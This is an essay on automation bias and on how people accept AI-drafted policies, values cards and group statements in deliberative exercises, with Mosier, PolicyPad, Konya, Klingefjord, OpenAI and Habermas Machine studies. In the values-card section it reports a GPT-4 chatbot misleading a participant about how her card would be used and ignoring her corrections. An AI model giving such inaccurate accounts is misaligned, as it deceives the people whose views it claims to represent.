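# Automation bias and the acceptance of AI-drafted text in collective deliberation

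## Automation bias and what acceptance of a draft shows

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists studying aircraft cockpits described it in the 1990s, and researchers later found it in medicine and military command. It may now matter to committees, citizens' panels and legislatures, because many of them work on text drafted by a large language model (a system that produces text from patterns learned in existing text). A committee that adopts a clause from such a model may have checked every word or accepted it without checking.

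AI text can reach a deliberating group in several ways. Software may suggest a rule while the group writes a policy. A model may use everyone's written opinions to draft a statement of what the group has in common. A writing assistant may suggest the next sentence to a member typing a contribution, so that the machine's wording enters the discussion under that person's name. Or officials may bring a draft law or resolution written partly or wholly by a model to the body that can adopt it. Some readers can judge the text better than others. Someone whose opinions went into a group statement can compare it with what she meant, but a councillor reading an official draft may not know that a model wrote any of it.

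In all these settings an observer can measure the acceptance rate, the share of AI-drafted items that people adopt. The rate is higher if it counts items that people edited first as well as those they adopted word for word, so it means little unless one knows whether edited items are included. It is much less obvious what the rate shows about the drafts or the readers, and the cockpit research explains why.

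### The cockpit experiments

By the 1990s, computers in airliners were calculating routes, detecting faults and advising crews on how to respond. In a 1998 study of pilots in "glass" cockpits, where screens replace dials, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues examined pilots' judgement when these aids were wrong. They traced the errors to the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that pilots relied on the alert as a mental shortcut instead of checking the instruments.

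They divided the resulting mistakes into two types. A commission error is acting on a wrong output. In a 1992 experiment by Mosier and other colleagues, an automated checklist in a simulated engine fire advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake. This account comes from *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a philosophical study of the concept. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it. The same study gives the example of a pilot on autopilot who fails to correct a slow drift in altitude. No alert has sounded, and he has not noticed that the altimeter and the flight plan disagree.

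*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research programme, describes an experiment that tested whether omission errors are anything more than ordinary inattention. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and 100 events across the flights required a button press. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and the map were always right.

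Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students who faced the same events without the aid missed an average of 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others. The aid itself was right on 88, so the students did about as well as the aid alone, even though they also had a working set of instruments. This suggests that a group that accepts whatever a drafting system offers will end up with text of roughly the same quality as the drafts, whatever expertise its members bring.

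The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that it caught about 81 per cent of events, when it caught 94 per cent. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both types. This is a correlation among some forty students, so it is weak evidence, but something similar could happen in a drafting committee where everyone assumes that the software has taken care of the wording.

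Automation bias can occur even when people have only one task to attend to. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found it in single tasks such as looking for cancer in medical images, although researchers had long treated it as a product of divided attention. Giving a draft full attention therefore does not rule out the bias, but none of this work measured how large it is for a committee with a week to read.

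### Complacency and justified trust

Automation bias is closely related to complacency, the term human-factors researchers use when people detect a system's malfunctions less well while supervising automation than while doing the task by hand. Complacency is a failure to keep watching the system, whereas automation bias affects the decision a person then makes, and even someone who watches attentively can decide badly.

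Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form of automation bias. In the weak form, which overlaps heavily with complacency, people follow the system without consulting contradicting evidence that they could easily have checked. In the strong form, people defer to the system even though they have seen the contradicting evidence or reached a contrary judgement of their own. Jovchevski and colleagues' best evidence for the strong form is an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in which players studied a partner's record, judged whether the partner would cooperate, and then received advice. Among players who had judged cooperation very unlikely, 6 per cent chose to cooperate when they received no advice, compared with 44 per cent when they received advice to cooperate labelled "AI". The label "expert" made no significant difference.

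The distinction matters for deliberation because the remedies differ. A member who never opened the annex needs time and a reason to open it. More reading time may not help a member who read the annex, thought the clause was wrong, and still voted for it because they assumed the system was more likely to be right.

Trust in a machine is often justified, however, and following it is then not a bias. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do. Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is sound and rejecting or correcting it when it is not. An observer who sees only that a person followed the machine, and does not know the right answer, cannot tell whether the reliance was appropriate. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), which Jovchevski and colleagues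 discuss, 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they dropped their own judgement for a conflicting recommendation, which improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct evaluation with a wrong one in 38.

Even the 38 are open to dispute. A sceptic can reply that an expert who is unsure of her own estimate and has found the system reliable acts rationally when she defers, and that a bad result is just bad luck. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that confidence is irrelevant, because trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and outcomes show whether it does. This does not settle single cases, since anyone who follows an aid that is right 94 times in 100 will sometimes go wrong without having trusted it too much. Their example of a loan officer is more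 persuasive. The officer judges an applicant creditworthy and knows that the scoring system's data underrepresent people with this sort of irregular income, but he accepts its "high risk" label anyway. He ignores a specific reason to doubt the system, and deference should be called bias only when some such reason is available to the person.

Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible, or "within reach", if a person with the expertise proper to the role could recognise the contradiction with proper effort. They exclude cases where an unreasonable workload makes checking impossible. By that standard, a panel of laypeople that adopts a subtly wrong legal definition has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias, while a panel of lawyers that adopts it may well have.

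### What changes when the output is a text

A cockpit alert is either right or wrong, and a pilot can check it against a nearby gauge. Hossain and Nawmi point out that writing with AI, by contrast, offers neither a separate recommendation to accept or refuse nor a signal of correctness against which to score that choice. They were discussing students' essays. A group that votes on a clause does face a separate choice, so the first difficulty is smaller in a formal deliberation, though it returns in full when an assistant supplies half a sentence at a time. The second difficulty remains, because two careful people can disagree about whether a clause is any good, and no instrument can settle the disagreement.

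Prose also gives fewer visible signs of a problem. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) contrasts older decision aids, which produced a prediction or a classification, with systems that produce open-ended claims and summaries. Such text can look complete, even official, without adequate support.

A text that a group is to adopt can be wrong in at least three senses. Suppose a panel is writing an LLM policy (a set of rules meant to shape how a large language model behaves) for a chatbot that talks with people about their mental health.

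The draft may contain a false statement. For example, a privacy clause might say that conversations with the chatbot have the same legal confidentiality as sessions with a therapist. *PolicyPad* (2025), a study of experts who wrote policies of this kind, notes in passing that they do not. A member can find this error by checking an outside source, such as a statute or a textbook.

The draft may have poor fidelity, meaning that it misstates what the participants think. For example, the panel might have split evenly on whether the chatbot may discuss medication, but the draft reads "the panel agrees that it should not". Members can't detect this error with a textbook. They need to compare the draft with what they think and remember and with the record of the meeting, so a member who missed that session has less evidence to use.

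A draft may also contain a bad or unworkable provision, such as a requirement that the chatbot connect any user who sounds sad to a human counsellor within one minute. The clause contains no factual claim, and it may express exactly what the panel wants. But "sounds sad" has no clear limit, and a service would need a very large staff to comply. Somebody has to think through how the rule would work on an ordinary night, or try it out, to notice these problems.

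A draft can pass one of these tests and fail another. Members who recognise their own view in a clause have checked its fidelity, but they may feel that they have checked the whole clause. Full scrutiny also requires reading the draft, testing it against evidence or one's own view, and being ready to change or reject it.

### Why a group might accept nearly everything

In the *PolicyPad* study, small groups of mental health and legal experts wrote policies with software of the same name, and accepted every rule that it suggested. Such a high acceptance rate could mean that the experts showed automation bias or that the software writes excellent rules, but several other explanations fit just as well.

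The drafts may be good. If every suggestion is sound, accepting them all is appropriate reliance, and a reader who rejected a few to show independence would make the policy worse.

Drafts may also be based on the group's own input. In PolicyPad, members first edited a chatbot's sample reply together, and the software turned their edits into a proposed rule. One lawyer said the suggestions helped when it was "difficult to put your thoughts into words". Members who accept such a rule are partly agreeing with their own edits, so their acceptance is some evidence that the rule reflects what they meant but very little evidence that it will work.

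Politeness may also lead people to accept a draft. The PolicyPad researchers observed that members rarely challenged one another directly, and suggest that members wanted to seem diplomatic, especially with people they had only just met. Objecting to a suggestion can mean objecting to the colleague whose edits produced it. Institutional pressure can also lead people to go along with a tool. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment software was particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. These people use the software without believing in it, and Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias.

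Lack of time may also lead people to accept a draft unchecked. The PolicyPad groups had 25 minutes for each drafting task, and one participant called the generated rules a potentially "huge time saver". People generally know that they ought to check. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said that they check its output at least some of the time. These are self-reports, and someone who checks some of the time may still let most of the output through. Kelley and colleagues also cite a survey in which knowledge workers named lack of time as a barrier to thinking critically at work. Time pressure did not make the pathologists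 defer wrongly more often, but it did make the resulting errors larger.

Acceptance can also be provisional. One PolicyPad participant liked suggestions that were not "dead on" because they prompted ideas for other rules. In a workshop, accepting a clause may only mean keeping it in the draft for now, not deciding to enact it.

Automation bias remains a possible explanation, and it may operate alongside any of the others. A sign of it would be that members had contradicting evidence within reach and either did not consult it or saw it and set it aside. A tally of accepted clauses does not record this. It also leaves out omission errors, because nobody votes on a clause that the draft does not contain. A panel could adopt all ten sound rules in a draft for its mental health chatbot, and so record an acceptance rate of 100 per cent, without noticing that none of them deals with suicidal users.

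## Principles and policy clauses drafted by AI from public input

The experts who used PolicyPad worked in small groups, and each suggested rule came from edits they had just made together. A language model can also draft rules from the input of hundreds of strangers, but then nobody who votes on the draft has read all of that input. OpenAI funded early trials of this in 2023 through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help decide how AI systems should behave. Two of the teams had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, write text that participants then judged.

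### Policy clauses from online dialogues

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, produced three short policies for AI assistants, on medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccine information. Each took about two weeks and involved 1,500 or 1,600 people in the United States.

The work began with a "collective dialogue", an online session in which 250 or 300 people learned about the issue, answered open-ended questions and voted on one another's answers. Each person could vote on only a small fraction of the answers, so a machine-learning model estimated how they would have voted on the rest. The organisers then ranked the answers by "bridging agreement", the lowest level of agreement in any demographic group. If 80 per cent of Democrats and 55 per cent of Republicans agree with an answer, and no other group is lower, its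 score is 55 per cent.

GPT-4 summarised the highest-ranked answers and wrote clauses from them. For each clause, the software found the participant answer that best justified it, scored how strongly that answer implied the clause, and multiplied the score by the answer's bridging agreement. For example, a clause requiring links to reputable medical sources scored 0.8 for implication and 0.6 for agreement, for a combined score of 0.48. The organisers read the ranked list, usually 30 to 40 clauses, and kept 7 to 15.

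Two rounds of comments followed. Experts from the organisers' personal networks, including doctors and UN staff, suggested changes, and then 250 or 300 members of the public responded to the revised text in a second dialogue. The organisers made the edits in both rounds. Finally, they recruited 1,000 people to read the finished policy, along with arguments for and against it, and to vote on each clause and on the whole. These voters could not change the text.

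| Policy | Support for the whole | Lowest support in any group | Support for single clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% | 63–81% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% | 76–94% |
| Vaccine information | 78% | 72% | 64–95% |

All 38 clauses put to a vote won a majority, including those that people had edited. But the organisers had usually dropped at least half of GPT-4's clauses before voting began, and voters liked some clauses much more than others.

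Doctors noticed that the medical draft referred to "trusted sources" without defining them, so the organisers added a clause ranking evidence from the guidelines of medical societies down to individual doctors' opinions. It was one of the least popular clauses, supported by 64 per cent of voters. Specialists can evidently consider a clause more precise without it being popular, so low support is weak evidence that a clause is bad.

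Konya and colleagues give the possible answers to the question about support ("yes", "unsure" and "no") but not its exact wording. They do print the statements that participants rated at the end of each dialogue. Across all the dialogues, 75 per cent agreed with "I would trust this process to create a policy which reflects informed public consensus" on the topic, and 79 per cent believed that "my contributions will find their way to the appropriate place in the final output". People in the first two dialogues answered before there was a final output to check, so they were expressing confidence in the organisers.

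In the second dialogue, the organisers introduced these statements by explaining that they had identified points of consensus and created an initial policy from them. They did not mention GPT-4 in this explanation. A voter who does not know that a machine drafted a clause may read it carelessly, but this is not automation bias, because the voter is not deferring to a machine.

### Values cards from individual interviews

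In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) gave each participant a separate draft to inspect. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person chose one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. A GPT-4 chatbot asked what ChatGPT should consider when replying, then about choices the participant had made and what they had focused on.

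GPT-4 drafted a "values card" from the conversation, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. Participants could ask for changes until they were satisfied, and 97 per cent ended up with a card. If an earlier card seemed to express the same value, the software showed them that one and asked how well it represented them, so some ended up with a card that was not drafted from their own interview. When the researchers checked these substitutions afterwards, 95 per cent of users felt that the shared card represented them well.

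Participants then voted on how the values related to one another. GPT-4 wrote stories in which a person moves from one value to another, for example from instilling discipline in a child to igniting the child's curiosity. Each participant read three stories and answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether the person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the link between the two values was added to a "moral graph", a map of which values people consider wiser in which situations. The finished graph contained 85 values and 100 links. Developers could train a model on the highest-ranked values.

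Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, meaning that they answered 4 or 5 on a five-point scale when asked "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" Participants also saw their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89 per cent agreed that theirs had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe this second result as people endorsing the wiser value ahead of their own. That claim is stronger than what participants were asked, because someone can accept that they lost a fair vote without changing their mind.

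A transcript in the paper shows that although participants could edit their cards, the chatbot did not always make the changes they wanted. One participant, who opposed abortion on religious grounds, received a card titled "Religious Adherence", which asked ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She approved of this only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate hers. The chatbot did not add this condition. It told her that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users, which was misleading because the graph is meant to shape a model that other people will use. She refused again. When the chatbot asked once more, she replied "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and it thanked her for submitting her value.

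The participant in this conversation read the draft closely, found that it misstated her view and said so repeatedly, but the transcript contains no corrected card. Klingefjord and colleagues nevertheless present the conversation as one in which the method worked. A count of completed cards would not distinguish her case from that of someone who fully agreed with the draft.

### What approval measures here

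Participants who approve a values card are mainly judging whether it accurately represents what they care about. They are well placed to judge this because they have just spent several minutes describing it. However, the figures don't show how closely participants compared the card with what they had said. The 95 per cent who accepted a shared card may have recognised their own value in it, or they may have been willing to accept any sympathetic paragraph on roughly the right subject. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how many people would also have accepted a card that did not match their interview.

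The votes on the stories are harder to interpret. The researchers designed the stories to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and acknowledge they do not know how much a convincing story can sway people. A "yes" could therefore reflect the value, how the story was told, or both.

The final voters on Konya and colleagues' policies had not written the answers behind the clauses, so they could say whether they liked a clause but not whether it was faithful to the dialogue. Their approval also depended on their general attitude to AI, as well as on what the clauses contained. Among people more excited than concerned about AI, 87 per cent supported the medical policy, compared with 54 per cent of those more concerned than excited. Excited people made up 31 per cent of the sample but only 10 per cent of a national survey by the Pew Research Center, and Konya and colleagues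 estimate that true support could be as much as 10 per cent lower than they measured. The worried participants may have had a good reason to object, for instance that an AI system should not discuss medicine at all.

Support for the policies also rose after participants went through the clauses one by one. Konya and colleagues regard this as basic evidence that participants were deliberating. It might also mean that people find it awkward to reject a policy just after approving a dozen of its clauses, and the two explanations are difficult to separate without a comparison group.

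These votes could reveal little about omission errors. Each run of the process collected around 5,000 written answers, and a view could disappear when the organisers ranked the answers, when GPT-4 summarised them or when the organisers chose the clauses. Bridging agreement prevents a clause that one group dislikes from ranking highly, but it does not help a concern that matters greatly to a small group and leaves everyone else indifferent. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out in *Position* that language models often under-represent minority views when they summarise, so the summary may lose more views.

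More diligent participants would not solve this, because the ideas put forward in a large online deliberation can easily outnumber those that any participant could consider, as *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) explains. Konya and colleagues' software attached a supporting answer to each clause for the organisers to review. That helps a reader see why a clause is in the draft, but not notice when one is missing.

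### The critique of the programme and the organisers' safeguards

David Moats and Chandrima Ganguly studied the ten teams' reports and interviewed or corresponded with several of the teams. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (2025), they argue that most of the projects shared six assumptions: that participation must work at large scale, that it should concern one general-purpose model, that a single format suits everyone, that the aim is to extract abstract values, that people should reach consensus on those values, and that participants should be a representative sample.

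Overall approval figures can hide opposition from a small community, because it remains small in a representative sample and larger blocs can outvote it. Konya and colleagues reported support by group, but they drew the groups so that each had at least 100 members. They therefore combined Jewish, Muslim and Hindu participants as "non-Christian religious", and the table of results would not show whether most of the Muslim participants had opposed a clause. A majority's choice also applies to the people who voted against it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the principles chosen in Collective Constitutional AI, a related project by the AI company Anthropic, would govern the model even for users who rejected them.

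Moats and Ganguly also object that the exercises were not binding. They quote Marci Harris of the organisation PopVox, who called participation with nothing at stake "market research". Low stakes could also reduce scrutiny, because voters have less reason to look for flaws in a clause that may never take effect.

A small exercise by Moats and Ganguly suggests what a vote on drafted principles can miss. They asked a group of teachers in Kolkata to try ChatGPT on a practical task, and the teachers had it write quiz questions. Moats and Ganguly expected complaints about Western examples, but the teacher who answered saw no difficulty with them. The concern that came up instead was that students might learn to predict the questions if teachers across the country relied on the same system. A panel voting on a clause about cultural sensitivity could have approved it without considering this problem.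 This was one informal focus group, so it shows only that open discussion can reveal such an omission, not that it usually does.

Konya and colleagues had built some safeguards into their process before this critique appeared. The expert review is the most useful against omissions, because the organisers asked the experts to point out gaps, and the doctors found one. The second dialogue also let members of the public raise concerns about the draft. The final vote can expose unpopular clauses but doesn't let participants add missing ones, and the results by group show opposition only in groups large enough to be reported separately. Konya and colleagues concede that the process included no objective measure of quality. They found no conflicts between the policies and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but GPT-4 made that assessment too.

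### OpenAI's later collective alignment work

OpenAI continued this research under the name "collective alignment", and much of it concerns the Model Spec, the company's own LLM policy. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which announced a new version that February, mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. In the study OpenAI reported that August, however, the public did not vote on rules.

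For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four AI-written answers to each of a series of prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and participants agreed with its ranking about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI concluded that people largely agree with the Spec. But participants had not read it, so the figure measures their agreement with one model's application of the rules, and OpenAI warns that a different model might interpret them differently.

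Where people disagreed with the ranking, either a reasoning model or a researcher drafted changes to the Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not validate the final proposals with participants, so the study does not measure how often the public accepts AI-drafted rules, with or without edits.

The same participants did rate some ready-made criteria in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). For each prompt, they scored six criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. This format makes rejecting an item as easy as accepting it and lets people add what is missing. Its weakness is that nobody else rated the additions.

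A language model, with human review, then reduced the criteria for each prompt to a core of up to four. Participants did not vote on this shortened text. Instead, 982 people in a follow-up study ranked new answers, and they preferred the one that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time. This tests whether the criteria predict people's choices, which approval of the wording could not establish. For any single comparison, the prediction is only modestly better than chance. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) also studied people's preferences rather than their votes on drafted rules, with 15,000 participants in five countries.

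Hitzig and colleagues published the full list of usable criteria alongside the core, so readers can check what the shortening removed. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list has 13 criteria. Under one, the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user requests it. Under another, it should include the Islamic context that helps explain the practice. The core contains neither, so someone who read only its four lines would not know that the criteria conflicted on this point.

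## The Habermas Machine: group statements written by AI

Unlike the voters on Konya and colleagues' policies, participants in experiments with the Habermas Machine judged texts based on opinions they had written themselves. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the system and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) reported results from 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, including those who supplied the training data. Most worked in groups of about five.

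### How the machine writes a statement

Each participant first spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. These opinions average 65 words. A language model then writes 16 candidate "group statements", each meant to express what the group has in common. A second, smaller model, called a reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and returns the winner.

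Suppose that Asha, Ben and Carol have written about the voting age, and that there are only three candidates. "Lower" would let people vote at 16, and "Keep" would leave the age at 18. "Careful" reads: "Young people deserve more say, and any change to the voting age needs care." The reward model predicts these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Lower | Careful | Keep |
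| Ben | Keep | Careful | Lower |
| Carol | Careful | Lower | Keep |

Each candidate is ranked first once, so counting first choices produces a tie. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the candidates in pairs. Ben and Carol prefer Careful to Lower, and Asha and Carol prefer Careful to Keep, so Careful beats each rival two votes to one and wins. Sometimes no candidate beats all the others, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares the strength of the chains of victories that link them. The Schulze method also prevents near-copies from splitting the vote, which is useful because 16 drafts based on the same opinions may be very similar.

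Up to this point nobody has voted. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the system infers people's preferences instead of asking for them. The system then repeats the whole process to produce several statements, which participants rate and rank. The Schulze method again picks a winner, this time from the participants' own rankings.

Each participant then writes a private critique of the winning statement. The model drafts revised statements from the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner, and participants rate and rank those too. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised winner. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

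### What participants preferred

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 participants in 75 groups of six and picked one member of each group at random to act as mediator. The mediators received training in writing group statements and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Nobody wrote critiques in this experiment. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated them higher for quality. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings, but the machine's advantage in endorsement remained after the researchers controlled for length. Since the mediators were not professionals, the result does not show how the machine would compare with an experienced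 mediator.

Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, also judged the statements. They rated the machine's as clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The article's summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages. The judges' view that its statements were less personal gives this some support, but the machine had no clear advantage in summarising opinions fairly, which is the rating closest to fidelity.

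Participants thought the critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in all, people chose the revised statement over the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred the revised version only because they had worked on it. To test this, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then compare statements that used them with statements that ignored them. The groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques, so the critiques did contain information that the machine could use.

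### Whether groups became less divided

Before and after the discussions, participants rated their agreement with a position such as "Taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group that split 80 to 20 scored 60. In the three main sets of groups, the score rose by about eight points on average. In the first set, the proportion of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

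Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not change, so exposure to other people's views alone does not explain the result. In an exploratory analysis, convergence was similar in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement. This suggests that people were responding to a well-made statement of common ground, whoever wrote it, and counts against reading the shift as deference to a machine.

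In 60.3 per cent of rounds, participants reported that their view had not changed, and in 30.1 per cent they reported that it had moved closer to the group's. Yet in 66.6 per cent of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view. So in at least a quarter of rounds, people reported no change of view and still preferred the machine's statement to their own. Perhaps it was just better written, since they had spent only five minutes on theirs. They may also have adopted some of its qualifications without noticing.

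Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure in a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. Endorsement was similarly high and agreement rose again. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change. Participants made these shifts without the expert testimony or fact-finding phase that a citizens' assembly would normally include.

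### How much weight the minority received

To see whether the statements favoured the majority, the researchers converted each opinion and statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured where it fell on a line between "agree" and "disagree". They used these positions to estimate how much the minority's opinions contributed to the position of the group statement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of group members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The weight probably rose because people in the minority objected to a first draft that suited the majority, and the model moved the text towards them.

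This is good evidence that objecting had an effect, but it is a coarse measure of fidelity. An opinion's position on the line accounted for only about 41 per cent of the variation in how strongly its writer agreed or disagreed. The line also shows only which way a text leans, not the reasons in it, so a revised statement could move towards Ben's side of the voting-age question while leaving out his main argument. Although minority opinions had extra weight in the text, the minority side gained members in 20 to 26 per cent of rounds, compared with 29 to 32 per cent for the majority side.

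### What people had to read, and what they could check

The procedure requires more scrutiny than a vote on a finished policy. Participants write down their own view before they see a draft, so they have something to compare it with. To rank several statements properly, they have to notice how the statements differ. Every member then critiques the winning statement in writing, so nobody has to speak up in front of colleagues to object. Because the critiques are private, politeness should matter less than it did among the PolicyPad experts. But a participant can still rank at random or write that the statement looks fine.

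The same privacy prevents participants from checking part of the text. Carol can tell whether "Careful" expresses her own opinion, but she has not read Asha's or Ben's and must trust the system to represent them accurately. The researchers measured endorsement by asking "do you personally agree with this statement?" Carol could truthfully answer "yes" even if the statement badly misrepresented the other two.

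Participants are also never asked to check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine cannot check them either and may produce an ill-informed statement from ill-informed opinions. If everyone in a group overestimates how many people claim asylum each year, the statement can repeat the mistake and win unanimous support.

Participants knew that an algorithm had generated the group statements. The main article does not specify whether they could tell which statement was the AI's when they compared it with a human mediator's. If they couldn't, they were judging the text alone and could not defer to a machine. If they could, their attitudes to AI may have raised or lowered the 56 per cent.

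The comparison shows which of two statements participants preferred, but not whether they checked either one. Both statements could contain the same false claim or leave out the same concern. To find out whether participants would notice, the researchers would have needed to deliberately put errors in some of the statements.

### Endorsement as a training target

High endorsement is also less informative than usual here because the developers trained the system to obtain it. In earlier rounds, 2,473 participants discussed 1,630 questions and ranked the machine's statements. The researchers turned those rankings into pairs, each recording that a certain person preferred one statement to another, and trained the reward model to predict them. For each person, the model gives a statement *a* a score *r*(*a*). It then estimates the probability that the person prefers *a* to *b* as

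1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))).

If two statements have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent probability of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises that to about 73 per cent. The formula does not distinguish between a statement preferred because it resolves a disagreement and one preferred because it flatters the reader or avoids the difficult part of the question.

The researchers also trained the writing model on statements that participants had rated highly for quality, and trained the reward model to predict those ratings. The machine had therefore been trained to do well on both ratings on which it beat the human mediators, endorsement and quality. The comparison was fair in that the mediators were also working for endorsement, since their bonus depended on it, but the machine won by being better at writing text that people endorse.

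*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the original team removed the system's components one at a time, the simulated election contributed most to producing highly endorsed statements. Much of the machine's success therefore came from predicting what each person would accept.

Such a system may learn to write vague statements because people find them easy to agree with. "Careful" won the election among Asha, Ben and Carol although it does not settle whether 16-year-olds should vote. Asha and Ben can each rank it second because neither has to concede anything. If a council adopted it, the disagreement would return when someone had to write the law.

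Some evidence suggests that the real statements were better than this. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative than the human mediators' statements, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the machine won by writing empty statements. But informativeness was the judges' impression, and the mediators had their own reason to be vague. On the line between "agree" and "disagree", 96 per cent of the group statements fell within the range of their members' opinions. Tessler and colleagues interpret this as compromise, but a vague statement would probably fall there too. A more direct test would be to ask readers what a council should do next if it adopted the statement, and see whether they gave the same answer.

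### Fidelity when hundreds of people contribute

In a group of five, the minority has at most two members, and each can object to the draft. Tessler and colleagues suggest that their method could in principle scale to hundreds of participants, with newer models that can process a thousand opinions at once. A study of much larger summaries gives reason to doubt that the favourable result for minorities would hold for groups of that size.

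Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about topics such as tipping and tariffs. Five language models summarised samples of these opinions. A separate group of 4,500 annotators each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary on how well it represented their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

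Hiring people to rate every summary against every opinion would be very expensive, so the researchers trained a small model to predict the annotators' ratings. They used it to score summaries by 18 language models on a scale from 0 to 1. To look more closely at minority views, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'.

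All the models represented the self-described minorities less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs but was about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. The best and worst of the 18 models differed by about 0.07 in overall score. The researchers also used software to identify opinions with unusual content. Across all ten questions, these opinions scored 0.036 lower on average, while randomly chosen sets of the same size scored 0.001 lower.

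The two methods mostly identified different people. For example, the software flagged as unusual one participant's view that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, but the participant did not feel part of a minority. This matters for omission errors because people who assume that others share their view have no particular reason to check whether the summary includes it.

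Zhu and colleagues' results need some caution because the small model's predictions agreed only moderately with human ratings, with a correlation of about 0.5 for representation. The model may also have been worse at recognising unusual opinions in a summary, which would exaggerate the gap. The paper's introduction still lists sensitivity to the order of the opinions as a second weakness of the summaries, but a test in the appendix, with two models and two questions, found no consistent relation between an opinion's place in the list and how well the summary represented it.

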